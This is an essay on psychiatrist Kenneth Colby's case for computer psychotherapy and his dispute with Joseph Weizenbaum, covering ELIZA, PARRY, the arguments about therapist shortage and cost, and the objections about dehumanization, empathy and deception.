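# Kenneth Colby's defense of computer psychotherapy against its humanist critics

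## Colby, Weizenbaum and the first therapy programs

Kenneth Colby (1920–2001) was an American psychiatrist who wrote computer programs meant to treat patients through typed conversation, and who argued from the 1960s to the 1990s that patients should have access to them. Computer psychotherapy is treatment in which a program conducts all or most of the therapeutic exchange. It is a form of computer-assisted therapy, the broader practice of using programs for at least part of a treatment, with or without a therapist present.

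Colby's best-known opponent was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote ELIZA, which many people regard as the first chatbot. Weizenbaum had little doubt that someone could build a working therapy program, but he thought nobody should use one. The two men had once been friends, and each published a paper on a conversation program in early 1966, one month apart.

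### A psychoanalyst and a programmer

Colby took his medical degree at Yale in 1943 and by 1951 was a clinical associate at the San Francisco Psychoanalytic Institute. Psychoanalysis, which Sigmund Freud founded, traces a patient's troubles to motives the patient is unaware of, and it relies on the analyst to interpret what the patient says. Colby wrote an introductory textbook, *A Primer for Psychotherapists* (1951), and then tried to reconcile Freud's doctrines with modern physics and philosophy of science. By 1958, when he published *A Skeptical Psychoanalyst*, he had come to doubt psychoanalysis as a whole. He objected to its data because an analyst could hold to an interpretation whether or not the patient accepted it, and nobody outside the room could check the analyst's report of the session.

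During a fellowship year in 1961, Colby became convinced that computer models of the mind offered a more scientific approach. A modeler at least has to spell out the assumptions in a program, and other people can run it. He joined Stanford's computer science department soon afterwards and stayed until 1974, when he moved to the University of California, Los Angeles.

Weizenbaum came from industry, where he had worked on practical systems for General Electric. Edward Feigenbaum, a young AI researcher at Berkeley, introduced him to Colby, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024). In 1963 Weizenbaum published a paper on SLIP, a set of routines for handling lists of symbols, and thanked Feigenbaum and Colby for their "continuing and generous advice and support". He explained that some features of SLIP came from trying to build a tool for behavioral scientists. He later used SLIP to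 write ELIZA.

In 1962, before he wrote ELIZA, Weizenbaum published a short magazine article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", that described a simple strategy for playing the board game gomoku. As Shrager points out, the strategy interested him less than the illusion of spontaneity it maintained in the person playing against it.

### How ELIZA turns a sentence into a reply

ELIZA processes the user's words with a script, a list of keywords and rules that the programmer can replace without changing the program. It keeps no record of what any sentence means. Weizenbaum (1966) described the procedure in enough detail for a reader to follow it by hand.

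The program scans the user's text from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. Keywords can have ranks, and a higher-ranked keyword replaces one found earlier. Once the program has a keyword, it discards whatever follows the next comma or period, so it answers only a single phrase or sentence. It then tries the keyword's templates in turn until one fits. That template splits the sentence into numbered parts, and a second rule builds the reply by joining a stock phrase to one or more of them.

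Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me" to ELIZA. The keyword is "you", and one of its templates fits any sentence in which "you" comes somewhere before "me". The program splits the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching reply rule joins the words "What makes you think I", the third part, and "you", so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you". The verb doesn't affect the choice of reply, and a nonsense word in its place would have produced an equally smooth answer. If the user had typed only "It seems that you hate", the template would have failed because it requires a "me", and the program would have tried a looser one.

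When a sentence contains no keywords, ELIZA prints a remark with no content or, under certain conditions, brings back something from earlier in the conversation. The most impressive moment in Weizenbaum's printed sample seems to come from this fallback. The user, who has been talking about her frightened father, types "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there.

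The script behind that sample, DOCTOR, imitates a therapist who follows Carl Rogers's approach, giving little direction and mostly reflecting the client's statements back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Because the patient makes sense of the reply, the program needs very little intelligence of its own.

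DOCTOR was one of several ELIZA scripts. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who recovered Weizenbaum's original code from the MIT archives, found traces of others, including one for teaching mathematics and one for psychiatric research at Massachusetts General Hospital. They stress that ELIZA and DOCTOR are not the same thing. The difference matters for the quarrel with Colby because inventing a general tool for conversation is not the same as inventing a machine therapist.

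### The Stanford program

Colby wanted computers to act as therapists. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) published *A computer method of psychotherapy* in a psychiatric journal in February 1966, a month after ELIZA had appeared in a computing journal. They announced "a computer program which can conduct psychotherapeutic dialogue" and raised the clinical question of whether talking to such a device could benefit a person with a mental disorder. Ranisch and Meier (2026), in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy*, treat this question as central to Colby's position. It set him apart from Weizenbaum from the start.

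The two programs would have looked much alike to a user. Both accepted anything the user typed and returned much of it in altered form. The Stanford program was designed to do more. Selmi, Klein and colleagues (1982), who were building their own therapy program, write in *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* that Colby's group meant it to question, clarify, reflect feelings, rephrase and sometimes interpret, as a psychotherapist does. Interpretation stands out because it involves telling patients something about themselves that they have not said, which a strict Rogerian would avoid.

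Citing the 1966 paper, Selmi and colleagues report that almost everyone who tried the Stanford programs felt "annoyed or frustrated" because the computer often failed to answer pertinent questions. They describe these users only as subjects. The complaint was about the conversation and doesn't show whether anyone felt better or worse afterwards, but it was a bad sign for a treatment that consisted entirely of conversation.

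Weizenbaum had the opposite experience that year. He wrote that some ELIZA users were very hard to convince that it was not human. Perhaps the two programs' users wanted different things. Someone curious about a talking machine can enjoy having a remark turned into a question, but someone who wants help will eventually ask for an answer, which neither program could provide.

In 1965 the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov visited Stanford and asked to see Colby's program, which Pamela McCorduck, then Feigenbaum's assistant and later a historian of AI, calls Doctor. Yershov typed that he was tired from traveling and being away from home. The program replied, "Tell me about your family", and he began to confide his worries about his wife and children while the others watched. In *The Promise of the Doctor Program* (2020), an excerpt from her memoir, McCorduck describes this as the moment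 when AI became more to her than an amusing abstraction. Yershov was a healthy man at a demonstration, so the story doesn't show whether the program could help patients.

### What each man wanted

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed using ELIZA for experiments on conversation, with no clinical aim. The experiments could test, for instance, how long a script could keep up the belief that a person was typing the replies, or what people would conclude about a machine if they knew it was one. Shrager cites this proposal and an unpublished outline in Weizenbaum's papers to argue that ELIZA was a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what they read on the screen, and that the therapist was a convenient example.

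The better-known description of DOCTOR as a "parody" of nondirective therapy comes from Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which also attacked Colby by name. By then Weizenbaum had reason to distance himself from computer psychotherapy. The 1966 paper explains more plainly that he chose a therapist because the role demands so little knowledge. The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that DOCTOR was a treatment. Selmi and colleagues note that nobody ever tested ELIZA in a clinical setting.

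### The broken friendship

Weizenbaum had two grievances against Colby, one about credit and the other moral. McCorduck reports that around the time of Yershov's visit, Weizenbaum was already beginning to say that Colby had ripped him off and that Doctor was just a version of ELIZA. According to Ranisch and Meier, he also spoke repeatedly of his "shock" that psychiatrists, and above all his former friend, were seriously pursuing the idea of computer psychotherapy.

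Colby rejected the charge of theft. In McCorduck's account, he agreed that he and Weizenbaum had collaborated briefly, but he held that putting real, if primitive, psychiatric skills into the program was his own contribution and justified the new name. He added that he was trying to make something practical, while Weizenbaum had done nothing to improve what was still a toy. Near the end of his life, Colby returned to the subject in a three-page recollection, "Dialogue programs I have known and loved over 33 years" (1999), which Ranisch and Meier cite as a different account of these events from Weizenbaum's.

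McCorduck suggests that Weizenbaum turned to moralizing because his claim to credit got nowhere. She is guessing at his motive, and she sided with Colby. She also writes that her later history of AI made Weizenbaum her determined enemy. Weizenbaum could have wanted credit for the technique and also sincerely objected to what Colby did with it.

It is harder to tell who influenced whom than either Colby or Weizenbaum allowed. Colby was advising Weizenbaum by 1963, before work on ELIZA began in 1964, so Weizenbaum may have picked up an interest in psychiatry from him. In 1964 Colby also published an article on the "experimental treatment of neurotic computer programs", in which the program was the patient. ELIZA's matching of word patterns may have come from Victor Yngve, Weizenbaum's neighbor in Massachusetts, who had written a pattern-matching language and shared the drive to work with him.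 The radio program 99% Invisible, in *The ELIZA Effect*, gives the opposite account, in which Colby saw ELIZA, recognized its potential and began to promote it as therapy.

The publication dates do not help much, since a gap of one month could merely reflect how quickly each journal published. The names add to the confusion, because McCorduck calls Colby's program "Doctor", the name Weizenbaum used for his script. The line that moved Yershov is also nearly the same as one in Weizenbaum's printed sample, "Tell me more about your family". The similarity might be a sign of borrowing, but it might equally come from the shared work, or from a memory that had merged two similar programs over fifty years. Weizenbaum published a detailed account of the keyword method, and the plan to treat patients with such a program was Colby's. It remains uncertain which of them first thought of casting the computer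 as a therapist.

### PARRY, a simulated patient

Colby's most famous program, PARRY, simulated a paranoid patient rather than a therapist. He and his colleagues first described it in 1971. It sorted each incoming sentence as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, adjusted three internal quantities representing fear, anger and mistrust, and then picked a reply from lists of ready-made sentences. "You belong in a hospital", for example, counted as an attempt at subjugation and raised the anger value. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reports a test in which eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the machine. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 wrong,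 about what guessing would give. Sixty-seven computer scientists did no better. With so few judges, the true rate could lie anywhere from just over a third to about two thirds, and Colby and Hilf conceded that the program would fail if expert judges could question it themselves. A follow-up, *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973), weakened the result further. In it, 69 psychiatrists were also unable to pick out a version of PARRY that replied at random (34 right, 35 wrong). Detailed ratings did separate the programs from the patients, and PARRY scored worse than the patients on understanding language. The test therefore offers no evidence that a program can treat anyone.

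### Colby's main public statements on computer psychotherapy

- **1966.** The paper with Watt and Gilbert announces the Stanford program and forecasts that a computer might treat several hundred patients an hour.
- **1967.** In an article on simulating changes of belief, Colby answers the charge of dehumanization by turning it against the crowded mental hospitals of the day.
- **1976.** Colby replies to Weizenbaum's book in the *SIGART Bulletin*, a newsletter for AI researchers, and dismisses its argument as "pseudo-moralizing".
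- **1995.** A short article in *Psychiatric Services* presents a program that treats depression with cognitive therapy, which teaches patients to find and correct distorted thoughts. Colby had developed such a program, Overcoming Depression, with his son Peter.
- **1999.** Colby contributes to *Machine Conversations*, a collection that Wilks edited (1999). Besides the recollection of his dialogue programs, he writes a set of comments on human-computer conversation and a chapter on his later software. In that chapter, *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, Colby describes himself as "a psychiatrist interested in using computer programs to conduct psychotherapy".

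## Colby's case: access, cost and the failings of therapists

Colby's case for computer psychotherapy starts with the people who get no treatment. He held that far more people need help than therapists can see, and that many of them cannot pay for it or are ashamed to ask. A program can talk with many patients at once and costs little to copy. He also argued that human therapists have faults a program lacks, so doing without a therapist is not always much of a loss. If the program does some good, withholding it leaves people worse off than they need to be. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

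### The shortage of therapists

In 1966 Colby and colleagues intended their method for mental hospitals and psychiatric centers that could not find enough therapists. They planned to use time-sharing, in which one large computer switches between many terminals so quickly that every user seems to have it alone. They forecast that a system built for the purpose could treat "several hundred patients an hour", but the method first had to prove beneficial, and the program was not yet ready for clinical use.

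If "several hundred" means 300 and each patient has a one-hour session, the computer would conduct 2,400 sessions in an eight-hour day, as many as 400 therapists who each see six patients a day. If it ran around the clock, it would match 1,200 therapists. These figures assume that all 300 terminals are always busy and that an hour with the program is worth an hour with a therapist.

The gain shrinks if somebody has to supervise. If a therapist spends 15 minutes on each session, reading the transcript or talking to the patient, 2,400 sessions require 600 hours, a day's work for 100 therapists at six hours each. They could treat four times as many patients as they could alone, which is a large improvement but much less than one machine doing the work of hundreds.

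Supervised use is also closer to what Colby and his coauthors described. They wrote that the therapist would help to design and run the system, and "would become a much more efficient man" because he would no longer have to treat one patient at a time. That passage is hard to reconcile with The Nation's *The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy*, a review of Hannah Zeavin's book on remote therapy, which presents the Stanford program as an explicit attempt to replace clinicians. Colby's 1989 paper with Gould and Aronson on the pros and cons also used the term "computer-assisted psychotherapy" in its title. But he sold Overcoming Depression to people who used it with no therapist at all, so his defense has to cover unsupervised use too.

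By 1976 Colby was making a stronger claim about need. In his reply to Weizenbaum's book, which Ranisch and Meier quote, he wrote that the need for mental health care "will always outstrip the manpower". This describes a permanent shortage. If the shortage were temporary, a country could end it by training more therapists, and the program would be a stopgap.

Treating a depressed patient has typically taken 8 to 20 hours of a clinician's time, according to *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression*. A therapist who spends 30 hours a week with patients, 48 weeks a year, could therefore treat between 72 and 180 people annually. Treating a million patients would take 5,600 to 13,900 such therapists a year. In the early 1990s, according to *The Nation*, the National Institute of Mental Health put the rate of depression among American adults at 25 percent, and Colby thought even that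 was too low. A figure so high may well include everyone who has ever been depressed. If so, far fewer people would need treatment in any one year, though there would still be many millions of them.

None of this shows that the shortage must last forever. Selmi and colleagues made a similar argument for their own program in 1982 but were more open about the missing step. They listed three ways to respond to rising need: accept the growing expense, develop suitable technology, or try radical changes in how society provides care. They chose technology because they thought it unlikely that patients and insurers could or would pay more. Colby's claim that there will "always" be a shortage depends on the same assumption, so it is as much a prediction about budgets as about the supply of therapists. Someone who grants the shortage can still prefer to spend more or to use cheaper human help, such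 as suicide hotlines. In 1961 the Anglican priest Bernard Mayes founded one of the first American hotlines in San Francisco, and such hotlines came to rely on volunteers, often with little training.

Colby also wanted to reach people who would not see a therapist even if there were enough of them. According to his Los Angeles Times obituary, *Kenneth M. Colby; Psychiatrist Was Computer Therapy Pioneer* (2001), these were the roughly 90 percent of people with mental illness who never seek professional help, because of cost or stigma. Training more therapists does not help someone who is unwilling to be seen visiting one, but that person could use a program privately at home. Selmi and colleagues cite studies in which patients were willing to give a computer sensitive information, and some preferred it to a clinician. Much of that research concerned interviews that collected information, so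 it shows that people will confide in a computer but leaves open whether doing so helps them get better.

### What the low price leaves out

Overcoming Depression sold for $200 and later, under the name Good Mood Program, for $99. At an illustrative $80 an hour, 8 to 20 hours with a therapist would cost $640 to $1,600. The buyer also needed a personal computer, but someone who already had one could get the program for the price of two or three sessions.

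Selmi and colleagues argue that therapy is expensive because mental health care is "pretechnological". One highly trained person does the first interview, the testing and the treatment, much as a craftsman makes an entire chair. Technology lowers the price by letting less skilled workers produce more with better tools. Under their proposal, technicians would supervise the computer sessions, therapists would have more time for difficult cases, and patients could use the program at any hour.

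The comparison favors the program because it sets the price of a copy against the full cost of a therapist's labor and leaves out the cost of development. Selmi and colleagues warned that conversational programs take years to develop. The National Institute of Mental Health stopped funding Colby's project after a few years, and he complained that the money would have to come from private companies once they saw "how much money can be made from conversing computers". If development had cost $1 million and 5,000 people had bought the program, each copy would have had to bring in $200 to cover that cost. With a million buyers, it would have been a dollar each. Colby's argument about price works best for a program with a very large market, and his sold only thousands of copies.

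Safe use also costs money, because a clinician has to screen users. For the trial of their program, Selmi and colleagues planned to give every volunteer an extensive clinical interview and admit only people with mild to moderate depression. A customer who buys a program to use at home saves the cost of that interview, but nobody checks whether the customer is suicidal or has some other illness.

The harm done by failed treatment is the easiest to miss. A therapist can notice that a patient is getting worse and try something else or refer the patient elsewhere. Someone alone with a program may conclude that therapy doesn't work and stop looking for help. In *Therapy by computer*, the journalist Alex Spillius describes telling Colby's program that he felt his wife no longer loved him. It answered, "you bask in your wife's affection". Colby conceded that the program's main weakness was "understanding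 English" and said that it needed more words and idiom. A depressed person who typed the same sentence in earnest might find such a reply harder to shrug off than a reporter trying out the software would.

### The failings of human therapists

Colby said that a computer doesn't "burn out, look down on you or try to have sex with ...", a remark Margaret Boden quotes in *Mind as Machine*, her history of cognitive science. He was talking about his own profession, having practiced psychiatry for twenty years. He told people who disliked the idea of an electronic therapist that it was no worse than the old-style psychoanalyst who hardly spoke except to say that the hour was up. He also thought that using a program gave patients some power. He told an interviewer that with a doctor, the doctor is in control, but "here you can laugh at its mistakes".

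These faults are real, and they matter most to people whom stigma already keeps away. Someone who expects contempt from a psychiatrist has a good reason to prefer a machine. But Colby was comparing his program with therapists at their worst, and most patients do not meet an abusive therapist. A program can also harm more people, because one badly written rule produces the same bad reply for every patient who triggers it, while a burned-out therapist harms only his or her own patients. And although a program has no desires, the company selling it has an interest in the patient's money, as Colby's remark about conversing computers shows.

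Colby had a more serious reason to doubt human therapists, which he developed in two books. *The Fundamental Crisis in Psychiatry* (1983), written with James Spar, is about the unreliability of diagnosis. A diagnosis is reliable if psychiatrists who separately examine the same patient agree on it. When they disagree, the patient's diagnosis depends partly on which psychiatrist makes it, and the choice of treatment may too.

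In *Cognitive Science and Psychoanalysis* (1988), Colby, writing with Robert Stoller, repeated his old complaint that nobody can check an analyst's report of a session. They argued that scholars who ask whether psychoanalysis is a science usually accept these reports and then disagree about how to interpret them. Colby and Stoller doubted the reports themselves. *Kenneth Mark Colby*, a University of California memorial by Spar and Michael McGuire, quotes Colby's description of clinical reports as "mixtures of facts, fabulations, and fictives" that nobody can disentangle. He concluded that such reports do not qualify as scientific data.

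The books indirectly support the case for computer psychotherapy. People who say human therapists give patients something irreplaceable often rely on therapists' accounts of their own work, and Colby had given reasons not to trust those accounts. A typed session leaves a complete record that other people can read. Selmi and colleagues saw a related advantage for research, because a program lets experimenters control the personal side of therapy far more tightly than they could with a human therapist.

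Still, if case reports are worthless as data, they cannot show whether therapists help or fail their patients. To find that out, researchers have to measure how patients do, and the same is true for programs. Colby's criticism also applies more to psychoanalysis than to the short, structured treatments that researchers were already testing by the time he wrote these books. Unreliable diagnosis is, if anything, an extra problem for computer psychotherapy, since somebody still has to decide which patients a program for depression suits.

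### Compared with whom?

The arguments so far depend on the program doing some good, and on what would have happened to the patient without it. A program much worse than a good therapist might still be about as useful as a poor therapist, and better than no therapist at all.

Over a five-day week, the 300-terminal computer could give 12,000 patients one session each, the same number that 400 therapists could see with 30 patients each. Suppose that therapists help half of their patients do better than they would have done untreated, and that the program helps only one in ten. The therapists would help 6,000 people and the program 1,200. If none of the 12,000 could have seen a therapist, the program leaves 1,200 people better off, as many as 80 therapists would have helped. If all of them would otherwise have seen a therapist, 4,800 fewer people are helped. Harm also grows with scale. If the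 program makes one patient in fifty worse, it harms 240 people.

Access is the strongest part of Colby's case, because even a weak program can do a lot of good where there is no other help. But the argument needs evidence that the program has some benefit, since reaching more people doesn't help if the treatment does nothing. That requirement may be easier to meet now. *Warning* (2025), an article in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* by a writer who found ELIZA "dull and dim-witted" in the late 1960s, describes recent chatbot therapy sessions as good and some of them as brilliant. It also notes that there have been only a few randomized trials, and an expert's admiration for a transcript is weak evidence that patients benefit.

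The choice of comparison came up again in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, where Tekin and Delehanty had published an article on the potential harms of AI psychotherapy. In a reply, *Against What Standard?*, Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum (2026) objected that the article framed the choice as one between AI and competent human therapists, whom many patients never get to see. They call this "idealized comparator bias". They argue that regulators should weigh a program's harms against those of the alternatives people actually have, including a waiting list or no treatment, and should count the harm of not offering the program. They also describe a "perfection asymmetry", in which people demand flawless behavior from AI while society licenses human therapists without systematically tracking how their patients fare.

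The two sides partly agree. Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum call Tekin and Delehanty's framework valuable and want to extend it. According to Ranisch and Meier, Tekin and Delehanty begin with the lack of access to psychotherapy and accept that AI tools could help fill the gap. One of Tekin and Delehanty's concerns is that tools available everywhere could make users dependent.

Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum are right that a patient with no therapist gains nothing from a comparison with an excellent one. But doing better than no treatment is a very easy test, and few people have no alternative at all. Colby's description of a good therapy program as the "ultimate self-help book" suggests a more demanding comparison with an ordinary self-help book, which is much cheaper. Selmi and colleagues mention a study of people with phobias that did roughly this, giving one group a human therapist, another a computer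 and a third an instruction manual. If the manual does as well as the computer, the conversation adds little.

Marginal Revolution's *Why even ‘perfect’ AI therapy may be structurally doomed* (2026) presents an objection to access itself, that AI therapy is "too available". Psychotherapy normally takes place within fixed limits, typically one session of 45 or 50 minutes a week, while a program that is always on has no such limits. Treatment at any hour, which Selmi and colleagues listed as an advantage, is a defect on this view. But the objection applies to how people run a program, and they can put it on a timetable. Selmi and colleagues' own program had six to eight sessions of 40 to 50 minutes, spread over six weeks. A company that profits from heavy use, however, has little reason to set such limits.

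A harder problem is that a cheap program can change what other care is available. Colby predicted that as insurers cut what they paid for therapy, many therapists would use programs to see several patients an hour. These would be patients who already had a therapist for the full hour, not people from a waiting list, and at four patients an hour each would get fifteen minutes.

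## The objections about dehumanization, empathy and deception, and Colby's replies

Colby's case for access depends on how patients fare, but his humanist critics appealed to what people owe one another, whatever the measured results. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum discussed a system that would interview people applying to a psychiatric clinic and write up their profiles. He asked whether it was appropriate to hand this work to a machine, writing that "the question is not whether such a thing can be done" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025).

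Yet much of the critics' case was a prediction about patients that results could confirm or refute, while other parts did not depend on whether patients recovered.

### Dehumanization

In their 1966 paper, Colby and his coauthors wrote that a human therapist "can be viewed as an information processor and decision maker" whose decision rules are tied to short-range and long-range goals and include rough rules about what to say in which context. They admitted that giving a program these processes to the degree a human therapist has them would be a considerable undertaking, but said they were working toward it.

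Weizenbaum attacked this passage in his book's introduction, which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted. He asked what image a psychiatrist could have of his patient if he saw himself as a rule-following processor and not as "an engaged human being acting as a healer". Weizenbaum also targeted the astronomer Carl Sagan, quoting him in a footnote. Sagan had imagined rows of computer terminals, like large telephone booths, offering therapy for a few dollars a session.

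The argument became more specific that April, after John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed the book. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon. Surgeons in general need some distance from a patient in order to cut, he argued, but after years of it many come to see everyone, themselves included, as objects. He believed a patient should never be led to see himself that way, and feared that computer psychotherapy "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image". He thought the resulting picture of what it means to be human would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

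The comparison with lobotomy works only if the program injures patients in some hidden way. Lobotomy damages the brain, whereas the injury Weizenbaum feared from a program is a change in how patients see themselves. Researchers could look for this change by questioning patients before and after treatment and comparing them with others who had a human therapist or a self-help manual. Weizenbaum offered no evidence of this kind, and because his claim includes the word "necessarily", even a few patients who finish the program with their self-respect intact could refute it.

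He also made the self-image part of what "cure" means, since he could not see how such a system could cure anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word. This demand is reasonable, since few people would call a lobotomized patient cured just because the patient is calm. But it means a trial measuring only mood could not settle the dispute. The harm to culture is even harder to measure. Weizenbaum held that computers had merely amplified much older pressures toward a mechanical view of human beings, so even on his own account, the share that therapy programs add would be difficult to isolate.

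Colby had answered the general charge of dehumanization in 1967, nine years before the book. According to Selmi and colleagues, he replied that it is dehumanizing to "herd" thousands of patients into mental hospitals, and that computers might rehumanize people whom the psychiatric system was dehumanizing. McCorduck writes that a patient in a state hospital at the time might, with luck, see a therapist once a month.

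This reply works well against Weizenbaum's own definition. He wrote that people are dehumanized whenever they are "treated as less than a whole person", and by that definition a ward where nobody has time to talk to the patients dehumanizes them too. However, the reply doesn't show that a program would treat them as whole people. A hospital could herd patients in and then sit them at terminals, and Colby's group had proposed their method for hospitals short of therapists. The reply also does little to defend a program for people at home, who aren't being herded into hospitals.

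In 1976 Colby answered Weizenbaum's book in "The Weizenbaum controversy", which the AI researcher Roger Schank published in the *SIGART Bulletin*. Weizenbaum had called the use of such programs "immoral". Ranisch and Meier report that Colby dismissed this as "pseudo-moralizing" and argued that it would be immoral to forgo what the technology could offer. His argument is serious, because withholding a treatment can hurt people just as giving a bad one can, but the insult does nothing to support it.

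In 1976, though, nobody had shown that a conversational program helped patients, so society stood to lose only the chance to find out. That is a good reason to run trials. But according to Selmi and colleagues, Weizenbaum did not believe that even testing ELIZA in a clinic was ethically acceptable. His position is weak here because it would prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that could show his fears about patients to be wrong.

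Colby had already argued against waiting when he defended PARRY, his simulated patient. Critics had called PARRY crude and wanted more data on real paranoia before anyone built models of it. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1975) replied that waiting for a perfect model can stall a field, which matters more when sick people depend on its progress. But a crude therapy program might hurt people when it fails, unlike a crude simulated patient, so his argument supports building and testing early programs more than selling them.

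The same paper contains a possible answer to the attack on the "information processor". Colby wrote that a model keeps a few variables and neglects the rest, and that a living person is so complex and individual that the modeler has to simplify. On this view, someone can describe a therapist as an information processor for one purpose without denying that the therapist is also other things. Weizenbaum could have accepted this point, since he told McCarthy that a system of thought impoverishes our view of life when people take it for the only legitimate perspective.

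However, a program that treats patients does more than describe therapy. If the model leaves something out, a patient who has no other therapist goes without it. Colby's language also gave Weizenbaum some reason to worry. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby suggested that if a paranoid disorder lies in learned strategies, at the "program level", then "re-programming" the patient through words is worth considering.

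The geneticist Joshua Lederberg doubted that such language leads people to mistreat one another. In a review sent to McCarthy, Lederberg (1976) pointed out that the most savage tyrannies, Nazism among them, had never doubted that life has a special vital force, but believed that one people or creed had more than its share. He thought those who study the mechanisms of life were the least likely to sacrifice anyone to an ideology. His argument counts against the idea that a mechanical view of human beings leads to atrocity, but it has little bearing on the quieter harm that Weizenbaum feared for a patient at a terminal.

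Lederberg later revised the review, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments. McCarthy did not want to change his review, and Weizenbaum (1976) let his own answer stand in a message that September.

### Empathy

In the introduction that Computers and People reprinted, Weizenbaum writes that before he learned of Colby's plans, he had taken it for granted that one person could help another with emotional problems only if the helper shared in the other's experience of them. He thought the helper came to understand the problems largely through "his own empathic recognition of them". He knew that therapists use techniques to help them empathize, but he had not imagined that a practicing psychiatrist would propose to replace the empathy itself with "pure technique".

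Elsewhere in the book, Weizenbaum laid down a rule, quoted by Ranisch and Meier, that one should not substitute a computer for a human function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding and love". This rule is separate from his claim that help requires empathy. If patients recovered with a program that had never experienced anything, that claim would be wrong, but he could still hold that nobody should have given them the program.

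Colby thought a program needed only to "deliver the requisite simulated conversational goods", as he put it in his 1999 comments on human-computer conversation. His chapter in the same volume, *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, opens with Socrates' remark that certain charms cure the soul, and that "these charms are fair words". Colby seems to have thought that the therapeutic effect comes from the words, whoever or whatever produces them.

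Colby could have found some support in Weizenbaum's earlier writing. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum argued that the understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose, and that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely. By that standard, a program that takes a patient through a written exercise needs much less understanding than one that tries to console a widow.

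The strength of Colby's answer therefore depends on which goods are "requisite". A machine can prompt a patient to re-examine a gloomy thought, but it cannot meet a patient's need to know that another person has understood, at least if the patient knows it is a machine. His answer is thus much better for some kinds of therapy than for others, and weakest for the open-ended conversation he had set out to automate in 1966.

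The Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem also criticized Weizenbaum in 1980. According to Ranisch and Meier, Lem charged that Weizenbaum confused the question of whether technology can replicate human abilities with the question of whether it would be desirable to do so. Ranisch and Meier add that cars and airplanes work without imitating legs or wings, so a chatbot might work without empathizing as a human does.

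Lem's charge is partly justified against the claim that help requires empathy, because there Weizenbaum did infer how help must work from how people help each other. The charge is unfair to other parts of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which allows that computers might make psychiatric judgments and even get some of them right. Weizenbaum objected that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Berry, 2023). The analogy with vehicles is also limited, because it relies on the fact that a passenger mostly wants to arrive. Therapy is similar for a patient who wants only to stop feeling depressed, but some people go to a therapist partly for the company of someone who understands them.

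Lederberg thought the book overreached badly, but he found this part persuasive. He agreed that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of having been human, "of having shared love", and he thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would ever have that experience. He hoped for a wise division of labor between people and machines, and did not demand that computers be kept out of human affairs. Such a division is closer to Colby's 1966 plan for supervised treatment than to a program that patients use alone.

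Another of Colby's replies about PARRY bears on empathy, though it addressed a different objection. Critics had complained that PARRY did not reveal the cause of paranoia, which they said a clinician must know to treat it. Colby answered that doctors successfully treat many illnesses whose causes they do not know, citing insulin for diabetes, digitalis for heart failure, colchicine for gout and lithium for mania. By the same reasoning, a program might help patients without anyone knowing why. But doctors trust those drugs because they have seen patients improve on them, so the examples support judging a treatment by its results and do not support a program that has none. Being unable to explain a treatment is also different from lacking empathy, since a doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still understand the person taking it.

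Clinicians also objected to computer therapy. Selmi and colleagues cite Spero (1978) alongside Weizenbaum as an example of "resistance" to it, a word that makes an ethical objection sound like reluctance to learn new equipment. *The Inhuman Computer / the Too-Human Psychotherapist* (1987) calls it "understandable" that psychotherapists rejected conversational programs meant to do part of their work, but notes that therapists had reported success with therapy programs for at least twenty years. Therapists did have jobs to protect, but that does not make their arguments weaker, and Weizenbaum had no practice to lose.

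### Deception

In Weizenbaum's best-known sample conversation, a young woman types that her boyfriend thinks she is depressed, and ELIZA prints "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". According to *The Limits of Computation*, this sort of pretended sympathy troubled Weizenbaum because it turns an encounter that might have changed both people into an alienating one.

Weizenbaum's evidence that ELIZA deceived users came from the people around him. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations with it overnight, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that very short exposures to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

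These stories show that people confided in the program, but not that they were "delusional". The secretary knew better than almost anyone that she was typing to a machine. Her wish for privacy is consistent with that, since people also want to keep their diaries private without mistaking them for friends. Weizenbaum had been milder in his 1966 paper, where he wrote that users do much to make ELIZA's replies seem plausible but will not defend the illusion of being understood "against all odds".

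Weizenbaum had also tried to dispel the illusion. In the same paper, he explained ELIZA's workings so that readers would think less of the program, remarking that "few programs ever needed it more" (Weizenbaum, 1966). Four years earlier, in his article on gomoku, he had proposed scoring the author of a seemingly intelligent program by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. A high score is a success in a demonstration, where the programmer can explain the trick afterwards, but in therapy it would mean that many patients had trusted the program for a long time under a false belief.

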